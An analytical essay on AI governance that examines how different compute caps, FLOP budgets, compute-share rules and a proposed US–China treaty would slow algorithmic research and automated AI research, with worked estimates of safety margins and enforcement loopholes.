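How much a cap on experiments matters also depends on where the gains come from. Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of better data from that of better models. They trained models using different combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, where a recipe includes the network design, the optimiser and the training settings. They then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under an hour.

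At that size, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0. Replacing the GPT-2 recipe with the recipe for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) had already argued for a similar conclusion, citing the large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code in newer models' training data and the money that companies spend on data labelling.

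This does not necessarily contradict the MIT group's finding that two scale-dependent improvements, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for most progress, because the two studies measured different parts of progress. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and chose the best balance between model size and data for every combination, so neither improvement could show up in their results. The MIT group measured loss on a single dataset, so it could not detect gains from better data.

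The separate gains also overstate the total. Multiplied together, they come to about 44-fold, but Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, even though they say the separate gains are mostly independent. They also expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

If data are the main source of progress, a ban on large experiments would leave much of the research intact. Small models are fairly good at showing which of two datasets is better, and Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many data improvements by training models on different data. A limit on total compute would still hinder this research, because many small tests together use a lot of compute, as they did in the work on data for Olmo 3.

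Data may also run short for reasons unrelated to chips. Most of the datasets in the comparison are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much researchers can gain by filtering a fixed collection. Further gains may depend on people who write or label new examples, as DeepSeek's researchers already do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. If a shortage of data were holding research back, a modest cut in compute would make little difference.

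### Adapting to a long shortage

A long-lasting cap would also change which questions researchers ask. If algorithmic progress favoured large models partly because compute kept growing, researchers under a cap might develop methods that get more and more from small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement could still be possible on fixed compute, but only if research turned in this direction.

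OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company redirected research in August 2026 after finding preliminary signs that Astra, its most advanced model at the time, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number running it on other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

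The researchers evidently found other uses for the chips within days. This is good evidence that compute can be switched between uses, but weaker evidence that researchers can cope with a shortage, because the total amount of compute hardly changed. It also doesn't show that the substitute experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

Researchers might also find a new approach that needs little compute, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI systems might discover such an algorithm while optimising for narrow benchmarks. The transformer's advantage was visible in experiments that took hours on one machine, so a few chips might be enough to discover another such method. A cap might even make such a discovery more likely by turning thousands of researchers towards small-scale work,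 though nobody has a good way to estimate the chance.

### AI researchers need chips too

AI systems that do research add labour, some of which can replace experiments. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs and get technical help, and staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with research software. This help saves compute when it prevents a run from failing. In the records for Kyutai's speech model Moshi, however, failed runs and debugging together took 14 percent of the compute, so even perfect help of this kind would have saved only that much.

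The agents themselves use a fast-growing amount of compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's launch announcement of 9 July, reports that the share of research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. The announcement doesn't give the share, but it must have started below 1 percent, because it cannot have ended above 100. It could have risen from 0.1 to 10 percent, or from 0.5 to 50 percent. The second would leave far less compute for experiments. OpenAI cautions that the figure measures how widely staff have adopted agents and does not by itself measure research progress.

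By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs $384 a day. Customer prices presumably include a profit, so this comparison exaggerates the number of chips involved, but one researcher's agents could plausibly keep all eight chips busy. Under a hardware cap of eight H100s, a laboratory that used agents this heavily would have little or no computing power left for experiments.

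So far, agent use and experimentation have increased together at OpenAI. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown considerably, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

Under a cap on total compute, a laboratory would have to choose between running agents and running the experiments they propose. Greenblatt therefore expects a fivefold cut in compute to slow fully automated research by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.2 for human research. If progress is proportional to a power of compute, these figures imply that automation raises the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.78. A tenfold cut would then slow research by a factor of about 6 instead of 3.2.

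Efficiency gains would partly offset this, because they let the same chips run more agents. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. If that continued under a cap, a laboratory could run about ten times as many agents of the same ability after two years. The number of near-frontier experiments would not grow in the same way, so experiments would become scarce relative to labour, and the pace of research would depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

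Davidson describes an extreme case, which he thinks came from Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers work through the mathematics of neural networks in their heads and so need no experiments. He accepts that this is not feasible in practice. It also would not help under a cap on total compute, because an AI system would use far more compute to reason through each calculation than a chip would use to perform it.

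### How well agents run small experiments

In 2026, METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that made the optimiser Muon known. Cunningham and colleagues report that the test compared how much agents and humans speed up training for a given amount of money. In interviews, contributors to the contest suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply than humans, but their returns fell much faster, and their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments per run.

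One explanation compares research to picking apples. Agents quickly find the ideas within their reach, and more searching adds little until a more capable model is available. The evidence is thin, since the curve for agents comes from a single run. If the pattern is general, even a strict cap would allow enough computing for such agents to find most of what they can. At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys 1,500 chip-hours, or about eight days on an eight-chip server.

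Newer models do better on tests of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, scored 9.69 percent on OpenAI's own NanoGPT evaluation, compared with 2.65 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the company. On PostTrainBench Lite, a test of post-training, Sol scored 50.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 38.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, beat Sol on both tests, scoring 14.5 percent on NanoGPT. Either the scores are noisy or general ability is a poor guide to how well a model runs small experiments.

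Agents also still need supervision. OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

These results don't show whether the agents' findings would hold in large models. The speedrun rewards faster training of one small model, and a change that helps there may not help elsewhere. Muon, which came from the same contest, also worked in much larger models, but only after further development at Moonshot AI. A laboratory using agents would need to do similar follow-up work. If the agents produced many more candidates than people do, the laboratory might need more compute for large tests than it does now.

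Some evidence comes from full-scale use, but it concerns inference. In an article on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes improvements that include better caching and faster kernels, and says Sol made several of them autonomously. Engineers can measure the benefit of such changes on a running system without training a new model. These improvements let the same chips serve more users or run more agents, but they don't show that agents can find training methods that transfer across scale.

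### Would automated research accelerate under a cap?

Some people expect AI research to accelerate on its own once AI systems do enough of it. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in compute, human labour or other outside inputs. That makes their condition relevant to a cap that freezes compute:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

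They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. They base the third term on Epoch AI's capability index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition then holds if one more point of capability raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

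To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Assuming no gain from the earlier model, the return was ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. A return of 15 percent would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that research output rises by less than engineers' productivity because labour is only one input. They also think the return is increasing as models improve, so it may reach the threshold before long.

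The threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, instead of threefold, and inputs grew at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the observed 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, partly because of the growth in coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again.

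Taken at face value, the calibration implies that if compute and human staff stopped growing, today's AI systems would not help enough to keep research accelerating. Progress would gradually slow but not stop. The calibration doesn't show how quickly it would slow, or what would happen if a cap cut compute instead of freezing it.

The 9 percent also comes from a period of rapidly growing compute. With fewer chips, the same engineers could run fewer agents and test fewer of their suggestions, so the return would probably be lower. The 6.5-point figure is based on the assumption that better algorithms are worth as much as extra training compute at every scale. If many new methods help only larger models, their benefit would shrink while training runs stayed the same size.

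*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is more favourable to acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires that AI systems take over research tasks quickly enough and that the amount of research each chip can do grows quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, though he says this figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The second condition, efficiency, was usually harder to meet. The return in that condition has a central value of 1.07 and must exceed 1, so reducing it by about 6 percent would prevent an acceleration in the model.

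But the model leaves out experiments altogether, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so we cannot infer from the 49 percent what a cap on experiment compute would do. The omission may also affect the 1.07. Tadepalli gets this figure by dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, by the logarithm of growth in research inputs. He measures inputs by staff numbers alone, which grew about 2.4-fold. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which give experiment compute two thirds of the weight, inputs grew about 3.2-fold and the result falls to 0.8, below the threshold. However, the uncertainty about efficiency growth, which Tadepalli puts between 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold a year, is much larger than this correction.

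## What kind of cap would slow algorithmic research, and for how long?

How much a compute cap slows algorithmic research depends on which experiments researchers can still run. Governments could limit the size of single training runs, the operations or chips available to each company, the world's total stock of chips, or the share of compute that companies may spend on research. Some of these caps would barely restrict experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of MIRI, proposes unusually low compute limits but still adds a direct ban on much research into AI methods.

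| Design | What researchers could still do | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on single training runs | Any number of experiments below the limit | The size of each large run |
| FLOP budget for each actor | Experiments of many sizes, until the budget runs out | All operations, on owned and rented chips |
| Limit on each actor's chips | Long experiments, but none that need many chips at once | Who owns and rents chips |
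| Freeze on the total stock of chips | As much as now, or more if they take chips from other uses | Chip production |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Experiments that fit in the remaining share | What each chip is doing |

### Large runs and small ones

Proposals differ widely on how large a training run they would allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways of verifying and enforcing AI agreements, lists eight proposals. Those led by Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one led by Ananthi Al Ramiah would ban runs above 10²⁵, and MIRI's would ban runs above 10²⁴. The other four concentrate on verification and don't name a limit. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation does, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A legal threshold is not necessarily a cap, since the one in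 Executive Order 14110 only required developers to report their models.

On its own, even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would leave room for many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips could complete about 59 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every day. Under a limit of 10²⁷, they could complete one full-size run every 17 days. Research at the permitted scale might even speed up, because compute that would have gone into larger final runs could go to experiments instead.

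A limit on the compute used in a single training run would mainly affect research on methods that work best in very large models. It would do little to slow the search for methods that improve models trained below the limit, which are the methods that weaken it.

The effect of a cap depends largely on what the law counts as one run. The definition in MIRI's draft includes large-scale searches for good training settings, so a search with 200 trials of 10²² FLOP each could count as a single run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the limit. But a laboratory testing 200 unrelated ideas could reasonably count them as 200 runs.

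### Budgets for each company

A FLOP budget closes this gap, because every experiment uses part of it. Barnett suggests that a regulator could renew the budget at fixed intervals, or only after an audit confirms that the actor did nothing forbidden with it. The difficulty is deciding who counts as one actor. If a company could split into ten companies, or pay ten independent laboratories to run its trials, it would have ten budgets.

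A limit on chips has the same problem. The proposals led by Miotti and Aguirre also forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively, roughly the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If the lower limit applied to a whole company, it would leave each company with about half the hardware that DeepSeek reportedly has. In a year, 10,000 H100s could repeat the published experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations more than 80 times. If the limit applied to each cluster instead, a company could own several clusters.

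A chip limit low enough to slow research severely would also prevent a large company from serving its customers. A government that wanted people to keep using AI would have to permit far more chips for serving them, and those chips could also run experiments. A cap that exempts chips used to serve customers therefore has to include checks on how those chips are used.

Scher and colleagues describe several such checks. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, slow cables would let a data centre serve users but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

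These checks work best against large training runs. Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute generating text, which resembles ordinary inference. Generating artificial training data, testing scaffolding and running AI agents that do research are all inference. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. That assumption looks weaker now that agents do several days of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. Barnett writes that once models can automate AI research, inspectors would have to detect forbidden research among the jobs on a chip or verify that the chip runs only approved models.

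### Shares of compute and growth in the total

A government could instead regulate how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes that companies reserve a minimum share for outside customers and another for safety research, preferably research that is published. Companies could use the rest to develop stronger models. If they had to reserve all of their compute for customers, the rule would amount to a pause in development.

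*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the group's worked example, which requires 70 percent of compute to go to customers and 25 percent to safety, leaving 5 percent for capabilities research. The group's other options include a temporary pause and a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old. That rule would restrain research by AI agents without limiting human researchers.

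The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favours a conditional version. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, regulators would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to new applications, safety work, or efforts to help society withstand harm. This would interfere less with ordinary research, but it depends on someone recognising the danger in time.

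Unlike a fixed budget, a cap set as a share of compute allows more research as a company buys more chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a company normally gives half its compute to capability research and that its total compute doubles every six months. The rule in the example would cut the research share from 50 to 5 percent, but after 20 months of growth the company would be using as much compute for research as before the rule.

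The obvious remedy is to limit growth as well. MIRI's draft would allow the treaty's governing council to limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses. But a freeze on the world's stock of chips might take some time to affect the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. They could roughly quadruple their share by buying or renting chips that others now use, although the price would rise sharply.

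Gan's model gives a rough idea of how shares and growth interact. It covers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability advances at a rate of

φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

where K is the company's compute, x is the share for capability research, and φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The table shows how long the period would last under different rules. The 18 months is an assumption of the scenario, and the other figures follow from putting the new values into the equation.

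| Share for capability research | Compute doubles every six months | Compute frozen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 18 months | 32 months |
| 5 percent | 33 months | 100 months |

In this model, a freeze slows progress about as much as a tenfold cut in the research share, and the two together extend the period to more than eight years. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, although it matches Greenblatt's guess about how research responds to compute. The model also doesn't distinguish better algorithms from larger training runs. It is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

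### A treaty that also restricts research

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For existing models, it would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and data beforehand. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

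These limits still allow many small experiments. MIRI optimistically estimates that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore complete 50 runs just below the approval threshold in a year. Together, these runs would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the total used for all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

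The draft therefore restricts research directly. It would ban research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

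Runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list. Somebody who secretly found a better method in small experiments could not legally test it between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where its faults might appear, or use it to train a larger model. An unlisted technique in a monitored run would also give inspectors evidence of forbidden research. For methods that need validation at scale, the list might slow progress more than the limit on unmonitored chips would.

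Scher and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond compute limits, in addition to the steady weakening of thresholds as algorithms improve. First, a single discovery could cut compute needs as much as years of gradual progress would. The transformer cut them by a factor of 7.2, by one estimate. Second, a wholly different approach to AI might need few chips from the beginning, so a compute cap would hardly affect its development.

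In *The Closing Window*, Barnett similarly argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and he rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He relies on published rates of progress, which laboratories achieved with rapidly growing compute. A strict cap would probably lower those rates, so the case for restricting research depends on how much they would fall and how far the permitted runs are from being dangerous.

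Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban on research through regular interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They expect these checks to expose large secret projects, but accept that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

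### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 times the permitted training compute. Under MIRI's limit, that means 10²⁶ FLOP. The time until better methods bring it within the limit is

years = ln(margin) ÷ (s × ln(rate))

where the margin is 100, the rate is the yearly fall in compute needs, and s is the fraction of normal progress, measured in logarithms, that continues under the cap. If s is 0.5, the time doubles.

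| Yearly fall in compute needs before the cap | Time at that rate | Time if the cap halves progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Halving a tenfold rate in this sense reduces it to about 3.2-fold. The result depends more on which published rate is used than on whether progress is halved. It also depends on the size of the margin. If a dangerous system needed only three times the permitted compute, the margin would last a year at the threefold rate and about three months at the 60-fold rate. Barnett's "few months" is therefore consistent with a narrow margin or very fast progress, but not with a hundredfold margin and slow progress.

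A cap on experiments may also slow total progress less than it slows discovery. The higher estimates of progress include gains from distillation and the spread of known methods, which could continue for some time. Suppose compute needs were falling tenfold a year, half of that progress came from new discoveries, and a cap halved the rate of discovery. Three quarters of the progress would remain, so a hundredfold margin would last 2.7 years, instead of the 4 years it would last if all progress halved. In that case, keeping the outputs and weights of the strongest models out of circulation might gain more time than a tighter cap on experiments.

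Progress is also uneven. One discovery as large as the 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer would use up 43 percent of a hundredfold margin, on a logarithmic scale, once laboratories adopted it. But the margin could last much longer if most large gains depend on scale. At the MIT group's rate for very small models, perhaps 20-fold in a decade, it would last about 15 years. That rate leaves out gains from better data and post-training, so it is probably too low for planning.

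Regulators can extend the margin by lowering the limit as methods improve. In an emergency, MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council must approve the change. But a lower limit affects more harmless work. Another hundredfold fall in compute needs would bring the system in the example down to 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft requires no approval. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, that would happen 8.4 years after the start. Undeclared chips would also become more useful as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

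### Costs and unequal burdens

Barnett acknowledges that a cap would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Scher and colleagues also list costs to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and the loss of the American lead. Their draft would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

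How much users lose depends on the cap's design. In Gan's scenario, customers normally receive 45 percent of a company's compute, so guaranteeing them at least 70 percent would give them more, though they would wait longer for better models. Another policy in the same paper puts all compute into safety research for a year, then allows only enough capability research for the company to follow its normal path a year late. If all the remaining compute also goes to safety, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only about 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because growing compute makes the later years worth far more. With a shorter period of safety research, they lose about 4 percent.

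A compute cap can also hinder safety research. The AI Futures Project points out that some of this research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run. Under a cap on all compute, it would have to compete with every other use. Reserving a share for safety research avoids that problem, but inspectors would have to decide what qualifies, and companies would have a reason to label other work as safety research.

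Delay helps only if people use the time well. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slowing capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two. But in Gan's model, the minimum shares make a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing, because society then spends longer with dangerous systems without making them safer. Nobody has measured how much such research reduces the danger, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain.

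Different kinds of cap would burden rich and poor laboratories differently. A chip limit at DeepSeek's reported level would cut OpenAI's compute about 85-fold and leave DeepSeek and most universities untouched. A freeze on the total stock of chips would protect whoever already owns the most, because newcomers could get chips only from existing owners. Letting each company keep the same percentage of its current compute would preserve the present ratio between companies. Approval rules could also favour rich laboratories, since a large company can more easily prepare its code and data for inspection. Governments that want broad support for a cap would have to choose which of these inequalities to accept.

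Direct restrictions on research raise a different objection, which is that officials could abuse the power to track scientists and decide what they may publish. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. But they reply that uncontrolled development could put superintelligence in the hands of fewer than ten people, which they consider a greater danger to freedom. They also cite as a precedent the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. It is still unsettled whether that rule is constitutional, and AI methods have many more peaceful uses than weapon designs do.

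### Countries outside the cap

If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Researchers outside the agreement could also publish better methods, which people inside it could then use. To prevent this, the draft would by default deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join, while members could keep making and using them under supervision.

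A halt by the leader would slow its followers somewhat, because they would have less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a rival begins six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's methods. After the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to close the gap. The figures are illustrative, but they fit the evidence that followers depend heavily on the frontier.

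Gan uses the model to examine Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries would declare their compute, train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. According to Lawfare, research transparency is also central to the group's roadmap *AI 2040*. Transparency could expose forbidden research without anyone having to infer it from chip use, but it would also help a country that broke the agreement copy what others had found.

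The agreement becomes harder to maintain as compute grows. A country that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. Gan calculates that monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. Plan A's pause would last five years. The initial 12-month estimate assumes that the country keeps adding chips while it catches up. If both countries froze their compute when the pause began, the catch-up time in the model would be about 15 months and would not fall as the pause went on. In practice, secret progress in algorithms could still shorten it.
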